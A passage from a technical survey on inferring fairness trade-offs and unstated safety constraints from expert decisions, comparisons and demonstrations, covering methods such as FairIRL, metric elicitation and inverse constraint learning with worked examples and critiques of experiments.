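This is what the lender in earlier sections cared about. *Equal opportunity* requires the same approval rate among people who deserve approval, such as those who would repay a loan:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

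Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. A lender approves 480 of the 600, 240 of the 300, and nobody who would default. Equal opportunity holds, because 80% of the applicants who would repay get a loan in both groups. Demographic parity fails by 24 percentage points, because the approval rates are 48% for group A and 24% for group B.

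If the lender instead gives each group 360 loans, demographic parity holds. But group B has only 300 reliable applicants, so even if all of them get loans, the other 60 loans go to people who will default. In group A, at most 360 of the 600 reliable applicants can get loans, so the equal opportunity gap is 40 points. The lender could close that gap while keeping demographic parity, but only by refusing 120 reliable applicants in group B and approving 180 unreliable ones. Fairness weights describe how an expert would choose among such options.

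A stricter measure, *equalised odds*, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Researchers have started to use measures like these outside classification, for instance as constraints on language-model reward models in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026).

### Weights from decisions

Blandin and Kash's algorithm, FairIRL, treats each decision as a one-step task and assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum such as

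reward = w₁ · accuracy − w₂ · (demographic parity gap) − w₃ · (equal opportunity gap)

Their experiments use twelve statistics: accuracy, three parity measures, and eight rates for individual groups, such as the approval rate in each. The algorithm looks for weights under which the best classifier would have the same statistics as the expert:

1. Calculate the expert's statistics from her decisions.
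2. Start with a random classifier and calculate its statistics.
3. Find the weights that best separate the expert's statistics from those of every classifier tried so far. A support vector machine does this by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them.
4. Find the classifier that scores best under those weights, add its statistics to the collection, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when the margin is very small or begins to grow, and keep the weights from the round with the smallest margin.

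The lender's three rules from the first section show how the loop behaves. The expert's decisions follow rule Q, which has an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.10. Rule P has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.20, and rule R has 0.80 and 0.05. The learner starts with a coin flip, which has an accuracy of 0.50 and no gap.

| Round | Classifiers tried so far | Value of w that best separates Q from them | Best rule under that w |
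|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flip | −0.28 | P |
| 2 | Coin flip, P | 2.00 | R |
| 3 | Coin flip, P, R | 0.67 | Q |

The first value of w is negative because Q is more accurate than the coin flip but has a wider gap, which would imply that the expert prefers wider gaps. Trying P raises w too far, and trying R brings it back down. After three rounds, the learner picks the same rule as the expert and the loop ends.

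However, as before, her decisions would fit any w between 0.4 and 1.2. The loop stops at 0.67 because of the positions of the classifiers it happened to try.

In the real algorithm, step 4 searches all possible classifiers by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. A gap is an absolute difference, which isn't linear, but a linear program can handle it as the larger of two linear quantities (A's rate minus B's, and B's minus A's). This doesn't work for *predictive parity*, which requires approved applicants from both groups to repay at the same rate. The denominator of that rate is the number of approved applicants, which depends on the classifier, so the rate isn't linear.

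### Hiding what the expert could not see

The dataset records whether each person repaid, but the expert had to decide without knowing. If the learner could use this information in step 4, it would find a classifier that makes no errors. All the expert's mistakes would then look deliberate, as though she cared little about accuracy.

Blandin and Kash therefore require the learner to treat two records the same way if they differ only in the true label. If two applicants have the same income, job and group, but only one will repay, the learner must approve both or refuse both.

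This deals with information that the algorithm has and the expert lacked, but human experts probably often have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an admissions officer reads essays and remembers interviews. If the dataset contains neither, the learner may wrongly infer a preference about groups from decisions she based on them. The experiments couldn't show this problem because their experts had the same columns as the learner.

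### Three tests of FairIRL

The experts were four existing fairness algorithms. One aims for demographic parity, one for equal opportunity and one for equalised odds. The fourth, BoundedGroupLoss, keeps prediction errors for each group within a limit. Blandin and Kash ran 25 trials with 25,000 records each. They used 40% of the records to train the experts, 30% for the experts' demonstrations and 30% for evaluation. The alternative was behavioural cloning with an ordinary classifier.

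The first test used Adult, the census income dataset, with race as the protected attribute. The experts that aimed for demographic parity and equal opportunity each produced a large weight on the measure they aimed for. The weights for BoundedGroupLoss had no clear pattern. Blandin and Kash report "polarizing values" for the equalised-odds expert's weights on equal opportunity and on parity of true negative rates, and consider them consistent with its goal. But by their definitions, equalised odds requires both kinds of parity, so if the two weights had opposite signs, one of them was wrong.

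FairIRL's classifiers matched every expert's statistics more closely than cloning did, except for BoundedGroupLoss, where cloning was slightly closer. The aim was to recover the expert's own trade-off, so a learner that learns a different one has made an error, even if some people would prefer the result. Blandin and Kash instead describe this exception as a strategic trade in favour of other fairness measures.

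The second test resembles the move from California to Texas in the clustering example. FairIRL learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to build a classifier for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. Blandin and Kash compared this classifier with experts trained on Mississippi data. FairIRL generally came closer to those experts than a clone trained on Massachusetts data did, especially for the experts that aimed for demographic parity and equal opportunity. For the other two experts, it did slightly worse than cloning on predictive parity and on the equivalent measure for people who were refused.

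To test whether FairIRL generalised, the evaluation included four fairness measures that were not among the method's twelve statistics. Two of them, parity of false positive rates and of false negative rates, always equal measures among the twelve, since a group's false positive rate is one minus its true negative rate. Only the two predictive measures are new, so cloning's better results on them are more important than they look.

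The Mississippi comparison also favours FairIRL because FairIRL's last step uses the true incomes of people in the Mississippi dataset, while the clone never sees any Mississippi data. Part of FairIRL's advantage may therefore come from local labels rather than from knowing the expert's preferences. A classifier trained on the Mississippi data with a standard demographic parity constraint would have been a useful third baseline.

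In the third test, FairIRL used weights learned from Adult to build a classifier for Boston Housing, a dataset about house prices in different districts. Cloning can't be used here, because a model that predicts decisions from a person's age and job can't take a district as input. When the expert aimed for demographic parity or equal opportunity, the results were very similar to those of experts trained on the housing data. They were less close for the other two goals. This is the best evidence that the weights can transfer a preference to a new domain. But the expert in both domains was the same algorithm with the same goal, so the test only shows that the weights transfer when the preference stays the same. A human expert might want a different balance in housing than in employment.

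Each trial used about 7,500 decisions, compared with 17 to 24 small groupings for the largest dataset in the clustering experiments. Estimating the statistics accurately requires this much data. If a fifth of the applicants are from the smaller group and the expert approves a quarter of everyone, the typical sampling error in the approval gap is about 1.25 percentage points with 7,500 decisions, but about 12.5 points with 75, which is more than the whole gap under rule Q. A bank may well have 7,500 past decisions, but an ethics committee asked to demonstrate good practice will not produce that many.

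### Weights from comparisons between classifiers

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo ask the expert which of two classifiers she prefers, given each one's error rates. For two groups and two classes, they assume that she wants to minimise

cost = (1 − λ) · (a₁·FN + a₂·FP) + λ · (b₁·|FN gap| + b₂·|FP gap|)

FN is the share of reliable applicants the classifier refuses, and FP is the share of unreliable applicants it approves. The gaps are the differences in these rates between the groups. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how bad each error is, b₁ and b₂ measure how bad each gap is, and λ sets the balance between errors and gaps.

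When b₂ = 0, the fairness part is equal opportunity, but no choice of weights gives demographic parity. In the example with 600 and 300 reliable applicants, the lender's first policy has the same FN and the same FP in both groups, so it is perfectly fair under the formula despite the 24-point difference in approval rates. An expert who objects to that difference has an objective outside the family, and the algorithm would fit the wrong weights to her answers.

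The search is easiest to understand without groups, as in the cancer diagnosis example from *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022). A doctor gives weight a to true negatives and 1 − a to true positives. The best classifier for her reports cancer whenever it estimates the probability of cancer to be at least a, so finding her preferred threshold reveals a. The algorithm picks five evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1, and the doctor compares each with the next. As the threshold increases, her satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls, so her four answers are enough to discard half the range. The algorithm then repeats this on the remaining half.

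Groups complicate this because an absolute difference changes direction at zero. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing classifiers for which the direction is known in advance:

- To find a₁ and a₂, they show classifiers with the same error rates in both groups, so there is no gap to consider.
- To find b₁ and b₂, they give one group a classifier that treats everyone alike, for example by refusing them all, and vary the other group's error rates. They then repeat the search with a classifier that approves them all.
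- To find λ, they give one group a coin flip and vary the other group's error rates. For each guess at λ, the algorithm works out which classifier should be best, and the expert likes the result most when the guess is right.

In the second stage, an expert has to make strange judgements about which of two classifiers she prefers when both reject every applicant from one group. She might refuse to answer, or she might react far more strongly to a gap of that size than to the small gaps that matter in practice. The formula assumes that a gap ten times as large is ten times as bad, so it would apply her reaction to extreme cases to ordinary ones.

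Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, relax this assumption by allowing penalties that grow with the square of the gap. A curve is almost straight over a small range, so they run the earlier search in several small regions and combine the slopes. In the fairness version, the classifiers they ask about decide one group's outcomes by coin flip.

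### How many comparisons, and how many mistakes

The number of comparisons is proportional to the number of unknown weights times log(1/ε), where ε is the precision of the search. For two classes and two groups with ε = 0.001, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo's formula gives about 550 comparisons (using log base 2, since each round halves the range). The procedure repeats each of its main searches four times, but here each search has only one ratio to find, so about 170 comparisons should be enough. With five classes and five groups, the formula gives about 68,000.

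The quadratic version took an average of 332 comparisons for two classes and two groups, at a precision of 0.01, and about 19,000 for five of each. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues prove that no comparison-based method can do much better without further assumptions about the metric, for example that several kinds of error are equally bad.

They suggest that internet companies could collect the answers by testing two classifiers on different users and treating higher engagement as a preference. This would provide enough answers, but they would no longer come from an expert. Engagement is also itself a proxy, and users who click more are not expressing a judgment about fairness.

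Both papers prove that the search tolerates some mistakes. The expert may answer wrongly when two classifiers differ by less than e on her own metric, but she must be right about all larger differences. The bound on the error in the first set of weights then includes a term proportional to √(e/ρ), where ρ measures how widely the classifiers in the questions can vary. With e = 0.01 and the simulations' value of ρ = 0.2, √(e/ρ) is about 0.22, which is large for weights whose squares sum to 1, though the bound also multiplies it by an unspecified constant.

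People also sometimes answer easy questions wrongly, which the model rules out. Someone who gets 2% of clear questions wrong has about a one in three chance of making at least one error in 20 comparisons. After an early error, the search can discard the half of the range that contains the right answer, and it never goes back to it. The Bradley-Terry model does allow for such errors.

In simulations without such slips, the method worked well. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues generated random quadratic fairness metrics and used them to rank real classifiers trained on Adult. They measured agreement with the true ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one:

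| Metric used for ranking | Kendall's tau on Adult |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on every error and every gap | 0.38 |
| True error weights, no fairness term | 0.59 |
| Elicited with the 2020 method | 0.96 |
| Elicited with the quadratic method | 1.00 |

The 2020 method did well even though it assumed the wrong form for the fairness cost. The standard metric with equal weights did worse than one that ignored fairness, which suggests that choosing a common fairness measure by default can be a poor substitute for asking people what they want. How much worse the default is in practice depends on people's actual preferences, which the random metrics used in the simulations may not reflect.

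### What the user study measured

*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* includes a study with ten human participants, which Ali and colleagues report in more detail. Participants compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, and their answers determined a single number, the weight on true positives relative to true negatives. The task had no groups, so the study did not elicit a fairness metric.

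Five rounds of up to four comparisons determined the weight for each person. Participants then answered 15 more questions about random pairs of classifiers, without knowing that this was a test. The elicited metrics predicted 136 of the 150 answers, or 91%. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 73% to 100%, and was above 85% for nine of the ten.

This result is hard to judge because there was no baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. All ten people gave more weight to finding cancers than to avoiding false alarms, so a fixed rule that treated a missed cancer as seven times as bad as a false alarm might have predicted most of the same answers. The elicited ratios varied widely, from about 1.8 to 31, but the search was too coarse to measure the high ones well. A result of 31 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 63.

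The follow-up interviews are more persuasive. All the participants could say which error was worse, but not with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than stating a ratio. This supports using comparisons for trade-offs that people hold but can't put into numbers.

The participants also struggled with some questions about reading the displays, and asked for extra information such as the true positive rate. They were 25 to 28 years old and well educated, but half reported no knowledge of healthcare, so they were not the experts whose judgement a hospital would want. A fairness question would be harder because each classifier would need separate error rates for each group. Comparing two classifiers across two groups would involve four sets of error rates instead of two.

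### The two methods side by side

| | FairIRL | Metric elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the expert | About 7,500 decisions per trial | About 170 to 550 comparisons for two groups and two classes |
| What she has to judge | One person at a time | Error rates for whole groups |
| Measure it leaves out | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Evidence from people | None | Ten people, with no fairness measure |
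| Evidence of transfer | Two tests with algorithmic experts | None |

Learning from comparisons takes fewer answers than learning from decisions, because the algorithm chooses each question to be useful and each answer is based on a summary of how a classifier treats thousands of people. However, the expert has to understand those summaries, and an experienced loan officer can decide about applicants without knowing what a false negative rate is.

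The expert may also be unaware of the overall pattern in her decisions. If she unconsciously holds one group to a higher standard, FairIRL will measure a wide gap between groups and infer that she cares little about parity. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their method can learn an expert's bias in this way. Comparisons show her the gap, so she may notice it and reject a classifier that behaves exactly as she does. Comparisons don't remove prejudices that she would defend, and neither method corrects biased labels. If a bank has repayment data only for people it approved in the past, both accuracy and equal opportunity will reflect those earlier choices.

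*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) suggests that groups of ethicists or other decision makers could answer the questions, but they would then have to agree. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), where people chose fairness measures and set limits for them, one participant set the group fairness threshold at 5% and another at 17%. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) found that 89% of participants in a job-matching study fell into clusters whose members cared only about predictive performance, while members of the smaller clusters were generally concerned with fairness. Averaging all their answers would give little weight to the minority's concern.

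People may also want a kind of fairness that Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo's formula can't express. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, participants gave the most weight to accuracy equality, which requires predictions to be equally accurate for every group. The lender's first policy is 88% accurate for group A and 94% for group B, yet both gaps in the formula are zero. FairIRL could include accuracy equality, although it was not one of the twelve statistics in the experiments.

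Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo argue that a metric learned from one population can be used for another if the expert believes the context and trade-offs are the same. This is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to the expert, and they did not test it. FairIRL has been tested on transfer, but in one important case the expert's decisions may not determine its weights precisely enough. Suppose an expert insists on demographic parity, and closing the last point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.4 points in Massachusetts. Any fairness weight w above 0.4 then produces parity there, so her decisions would be the same whether w were 0.5 or 5. If closing the last point lowers accuracy by 0.8 points in Mississippi, a learner that chose 0.5 will leave a gap she would not accept. The good results for the demographic parity expert suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for those two states.

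### Fairness towards other agents

Observing an expert in more than one situation can narrow down her weights, and Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, show how much this can matter. They study agents who act together in a game. Each agent has rewards of its own and a fairness level λ, which says how much it values the rewards of the others:

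total reward = own reward + λ × (average reward of the other agents)

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. Their example of a positive λ is a parent who plays weak moves at chess so a child can enjoy winning.

An observer has to infer both the agent's own rewards and λ, and they are easy to confuse. If a cook keeps stepping aside and her partner then serves the soup, she may value her partner's success or just prefer standing where she moves to. Villin and Dimitrakakis address this by varying the agent's partners. An explanation has to fit the agent's behaviour with every partner, so each new pairing can rule some out.

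They tested this with simulated agents in small random games and in a cooking task where players earned a point for each soup they delivered. With 3,072 demonstrations of the cooking task, these were the average errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

| Agents observed | Error in λ | Error in own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two, always paired with each other | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| Three, in every possible pair | 0.46 | 0.21 |

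With a single pair, the estimates of λ were worse than guessing, even though each demonstration was 1,000 steps long. Adding a third agent cut the error by more than half without adding any demonstrations. This agrees with Larian and colleagues' theorem about feedback from a single environment.

The setting was also favourable because the algorithm knew the rules of the game, and all agents had the same individual rewards and differed only in λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried six combinations of model and sampling method, but in the random games only one could consistently separate fairness from individual rewards, and they don't know why some of the others did badly.

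Their λ also measures something different from group fairness. With two agents and λ = 1, an outcome where one gets 10 points and the other gets none is worth as much as one where both get 5, so such an agent is generous but doesn't care about equality. The reward would need a term for the difference between the agents, like the gap in FairIRL, to represent a lender who objects to unequal approval rates.

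## Learning unstated constraints in sequential tasks

The fairness constraints in the last two sections applied to single decisions. In a task with many steps, such as driving, an expert also reveals what she avoids along the way. Inverse constraint learning assumes the reward is known and looks for places where the expert passed up reward for no apparent reason. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an agent that gets more reward for taking a shorter route to its goal. The shorter route crosses a bridge with a lion on it, which the reward doesn't account for, so an agent trained on the reward alone will cross the bridge. If it sees an expert take the longer route, it can infer that the bridge is off limits, even without knowing why.

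### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Boltzmann model of demonstrations and give a probability of zero to any route that breaks a constraint C:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z(C) if the route obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all routes that C allows. Banning routes makes Z(C) smaller, so every remaining route becomes more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any route the expert took.

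Consider a small grid:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| Start | M | Goal |

Each move goes up, down, left or right and costs 1 point, and nobody visits a square twice. There are 11 possible routes. Without constraints, the two-move route through M has a probability of 67%. The expert instead goes through D, E and F, a four-move route with a probability of only 9%. The algorithm then works as follows:

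1. For each square, add up the probabilities of the routes that use it. The total is 87% for M, 6% for B, and 4% each for A and C.
2. Rule out the squares the expert used, which are D, E and F.
3. Ban the remaining square with the highest total. This is M, and banning it raises the probability of the expert's route to 71%.
4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when another ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

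Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the KL divergence between the demonstrated routes and the predicted ones. Banning M reduces it by 2.07, and banning B too would reduce it by another 0.34. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.1, so after this one demonstration the algorithm would wrongly ban B as well. More demonstrations correct the mistake, because an expert who avoids only M should pass through B 29% of the time, and ten demonstrations therefore have about a 97% chance of including B at least once.

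The method can also infer bans on actions and on features of the environment. On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it found constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had estimated the reward from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected that something was in the way, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and also marked three squares outside it.

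The list of candidates has to be limited, because an algorithm that could ban any combination of squares at once would fit the demonstrations best by banning every square the expert didn't enter. Scobee and Sastry add one simple ban at a time, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that explicitly penalizes the number of bans. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the expert crosses M even once in a thousand trips, the algorithm can't ban it.

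### A game between a policy and a constraint

Adding up the probabilities of all possible routes is impractical for a robot with dozens of joints, so many later methods alternate between two steps instead. The first trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint. The second changes the constraint to assign high costs to this policy's behavior and low costs to the expert's. On the grid, the first policy has no constraint and goes through M. The second step then assigns M a high cost, the next policy takes the expert's route, and the process can stop.

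In 2023, Kim and colleagues formalised learning unstated constraints as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The game covers several tasks that share one constraint, such as driving between different points in the same forest. Both players can be neural networks, so the method works with continuous positions and speeds, but every round requires training new policies.

A similar alternation can learn *soft constraints*, which limit a total cost on average instead of forbidding particular states. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. A hard constraint would apply this limit to every trip, while a soft constraint allows one trip that uses 5 units and two that use 2, because the average is 3. An occasional trip over the limit therefore doesn't rule out the constraint,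 whereas it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy it has trained. In each round, it raises the lowest cost among these policies as far as it can while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. They prove that this converges to the expert's behaviour if no other policy earns the same reward. In their experiments, they replace the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies, which is easier to compute but has no such guarantee. In four simple simulated tasks, the squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

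### Why the reward has to be known

Suppose an expert earns 4 points for the first unit of energy she uses in a task, 3 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. She uses three units and stops. She may have a limit of three units, or she may have no limit but dislike using each unit as much as she would dislike losing 1.5 points. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so more demonstrations of this task won't show which is correct.

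The two experts act differently in a task where every unit earns ten times as much. The expert with a limit still stops at three, while the expert who dislikes using energy goes on to the fourth, which now earns 10 points. A developer who mistakes a limit for a dislike will build a system that breaks the limit once the reward is high enough.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods usually avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is observable and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This is a convention for choosing among explanations, much like the normative assumptions discussed earlier. Inferring constraints is also closely related to inferring rewards. For some types of constraint, *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces constraint learning from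 a single task to ordinary IRL, treating the constraint as a correction to the reward.

A learner can use safe demonstrations without knowing the reward if it only aims to stay safe. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Lindner and colleagues published in 2024. The method summarises each demonstration by its average features and lets a new policy aim for any mixture of those averages. Suppose one safe policy uses 2 units of energy and makes 6 units of noise, and another uses 4 and makes 2. Choosing between them by coin flip gives averages of 3 units of energy and 4 of noise. If the unknown constraints limit weighted sums of these averages, the mixture satisfies them because both policies do.

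This argument requires the demonstrations to be safe but doesn't require them to be optimal, so the demonstrators' rewards don't matter. However, the method is cautious: it can't certify a policy that uses 2 units of energy and makes 2 units of noise, even though that policy would look better on both counts, because it isn't a mixture of the two demonstrations.

### States from which failure is inevitable

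Even with a known reward and perfect demonstrations, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and can only brake. Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

| Speed | Sports car (10 m/s²) | Ordinary car (5 m/s²) | Van (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m |
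| 30 m/s | 45 m | 90 m | 180 m |

An expert driving the ordinary car cares only about not hitting the wall. But she will never be 30 metres from it at 20 metres per second, because a crash would then be unavoidable. Her demonstrations contain no such states, so an algorithm will learn that these states are forbidden.

Qadri and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In control theory, the *failure set* is the set of states in which a system has already failed, and the *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which it can no longer avoid failing. The tube includes the failure set and is usually larger. But an expert who always avoids the failure set must also stay out of the tube, because entering it makes failure unavoidable. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two the expert was trying to avoid.

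The algorithm learns the tube because its constraint is a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's. In the proof, the unconstrained learner acts randomly enough to visit every state, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the classifier marks exactly the tube. Real demonstrations rarely cover every safe state, but demonstrations of many different tasks cover more of them.

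Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars, one much more manoeuvrable than the other, and about 200 demonstrations of driving past a round obstacle. They computed the true tubes numerically, and the learned constraints resembled them, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse. For the more manoeuvrable car, the tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. Researchers often test on highly manoeuvrable systems, which may be why many had assumed that the algorithm recovers the true constraint.

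The difference matters when a developer reuses the constraint on another system. If the sports car uses the ordinary car's constraint, it will be too cautious. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, it could stop with 10 metres to spare, but the constraint forbids that combination of speed and distance.

The van has the opposite problem. At the same speed and 60 metres from the wall, it satisfies the constraint but can't stop in time. A safety check that checks only the current state won't detect a problem until the van is 20 metres from the wall, still moving at 14 metres per second. A planner with a model of the van's braking could predict that every path from 60 metres leads into the forbidden zone, and brake at 80 metres instead. Qadri and colleagues argue that in more complicated systems, such a planner may avoid more states than it needs to.

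For future work, they suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. In the example, only the sports car's short stopping distances would remain forbidden, and these are closer to the wall itself than the other two columns are.

If the system stays the same, the tube can be more useful than the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to train safety filters, which change a controller's actions as little as possible to keep the system safe. A filter has to act before the system enters the tube, because failure is inevitable from then on.

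### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Most of these algorithms have to try forbidden behaviour, at least in simulation, to discover that the expert avoids it. Others need a stock of recorded behaviour that may include violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Their method has four parts:

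1. Train a model of the system's dynamics on the demonstrations.
2. Take short stretches of the demonstrations, alter the actions at random, and use the model to predict what would have happened. The default is 24 steps and 64 variations of each stretch.
3. Keep the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did, counting an estimate of the reward still to come. Treat these as violations.
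4. Train a neural network to give these variations high constraint values. A second training term applies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if a small change would raise the reward and an optimal expert hasn't made it, a constraint must be in the way.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the model and estimates are exact, every variation kept in the third step breaks the constraint at some point. On the earlier grid, the route through M is kept because it is two moves shorter than the expert's.

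In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.707. The average was 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main alternative, which also trains on data that may contain violations. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints. The largest improvement was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which went from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8.

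However, in the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues avoided unsafe data only when learning the constraints. To evaluate the constraints, they trained policies on the same suboptimal recordings that the other methods used, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. A developer with only safe demonstrations would need another way to train the final policy.

### When the known reward is a proxy

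In one sense the reward in inverse constraint learning is always a proxy, since it leaves out whatever the constraint adds. The method corrects the proxy in the lion example, but it can only make corrections by adding constraints. If the expert on the grid avoids M because she prefers the view from E, the algorithm will infer that M is forbidden. This does no harm until circumstances change. If someone blocked the other squares, she would cross M, but the system would not move.

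Yang and Sibai describe a similar error in their own method, which assumes that the expert follows a known controller except when safety requires otherwise. If the expert departs from it for some other reason, the algorithm may mark safe states as forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues expect the same problem when experts perform badly, since their method would probably infer nonexistent constraints that make the poor demonstrations optimal.

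A proxy can also prevent the system from learning a real constraint. Suppose crossing M saves fuel but no time, and the proxy counts only time. Avoiding M then doesn't lower the expert's proxy reward, so the system can explain her route without a constraint. If the developer later adds fuel to the reward, crossing M will increase the reward, and the system will have no constraint against it.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much errors in the reward matter. They replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, and counted violating steps per 1,000-step episode:

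| Robot and constraint | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward, also fitted to true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the ordinary learned reward, there were 1.9 to 5.8 times as many violations, although results varied widely between runs. The results in the last column are better because the network also learned the true reward's gradients, which describe how it changes with small changes in state and action. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can remain effective with a learned reward if those gradients are right. But a developer who could supply the true gradients would already know the reward, up to a constant, so the middle column is more realistic.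 Even that column may be optimistic, because its network was trained on true reward values, while a hand-written proxy can omit something altogether.

### Constraints from comparisons

People can also reveal constraints by comparing trajectories. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) still assumes the reward is known and learns a penalty for each constraint. Users sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every pair from different groups counts as a comparison, so sorting 30 trajectories into three groups of ten produces 300 comparisons. The algorithm can test each candidate constraint against these rankings without training a new policy.

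Rankings alone don't show how serious a violation is. In a three-by-three grid, Papadimitriou and Brown compared a good route, a bad one and one that was slightly worse than the bad one. Even with all three comparisons, the standard Bradley-Terry model failed to learn that the gap between the good route and the bad one was much larger than the gap between the two worst routes. They had to let the user state separately that the first gap was about twice as large.

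This matters more when a constraint limits an average. Suppose five trips have true costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100, and the limit is an average of 25. The true average is 30, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that learned costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 would rank the trips correctly and identify the one trip above 25, but its average would be 16, which is within the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies simulated robots, where one collision often leads to more, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Policies trained with a standard Bradley-Terry cost model exceeded the true limit in five of six tasks. In the hardest, the average cost was 50.8 against a limit of 40. The paper instead trains the cost model to place unsafe trajectories above the limit by a margin, and adjusts that margin during training so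 that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labels. With this change, average costs were within the limit in all six tasks.

The simulated judges in these experiments never made mistakes. Real judges would, and Li and colleagues haven't tested their method against such errors. Real judgements might also reveal more about severity than these did, because mistakes would carry information about the size of a difference if they were Boltzmann-distributed, as an earlier section explained.

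Li and colleagues describe comparisons as more data-efficient than demonstrations, but their experiments used 20,000 queries per task, plus a label for whether each trajectory was safe. Answering the queries at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. Zhang and colleagues used about 50 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps for each robot task. When they knew the form of the constraint and had to estimate only one number, they used a single demonstration. The true limit was −3 for two of the robots, and the estimated limit was −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other.

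These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, because the tasks differ and each team compared its method only with others that use the same kind of data. The methods also need different kinds of work from people. Fifty demonstrations are easy to collect if an expert can operate the robot well and impossible if nobody can. Comparisons need only someone who can recognise a bad outcome, but some system has to produce bad outcomes for that person to see, at least in simulation.

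Asking people to compare short clips could help with the problem of the wall. Every complete trip that enters the tube ends in a crash, so comparing complete trips can't show whether people object to entering the tube or to hitting the wall. A clip that stops just before the impact can, because a viewer who objects only to the crash has no reason to mark it as a failure. She might still mark it down because she can see what is coming, so the instructions would have to specify whether she should consider what happens after the clip ends.

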